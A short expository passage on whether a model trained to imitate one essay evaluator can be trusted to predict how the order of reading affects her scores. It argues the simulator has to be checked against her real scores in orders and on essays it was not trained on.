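Replaying a model of the evaluator would measure the model's order effects, not the evaluator's. A model might closely match the evaluator's average scores and still respond differently from the evaluator when a weak essay comes just before a strong one.

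Training the model on her own answers doesn't solve this problem. If she always read A, B and C in that order, a model that learned any of the three explanations would reproduce her scores perfectly. If it were then asked to score C first, it might give an 8, a 7.5 or a 6, depending on its built-in assumptions and what it had learned from other people.

To find out which is right, the analyst would have to compare the simulator's scores with the evaluator's real scores in several orders. If it accurately predicted her scores in orders it wasn't trained on, the analyst would have some reason to trust it on others and could save her a lot of reading. But she would already have read the essays before scoring them in a new order, unless the analyst used new essays each time. With new essays, the test would show whether the simulator captures how she generally responds to order, and the analyst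 would have to assume that her responses to A, B and C followed the same pattern.
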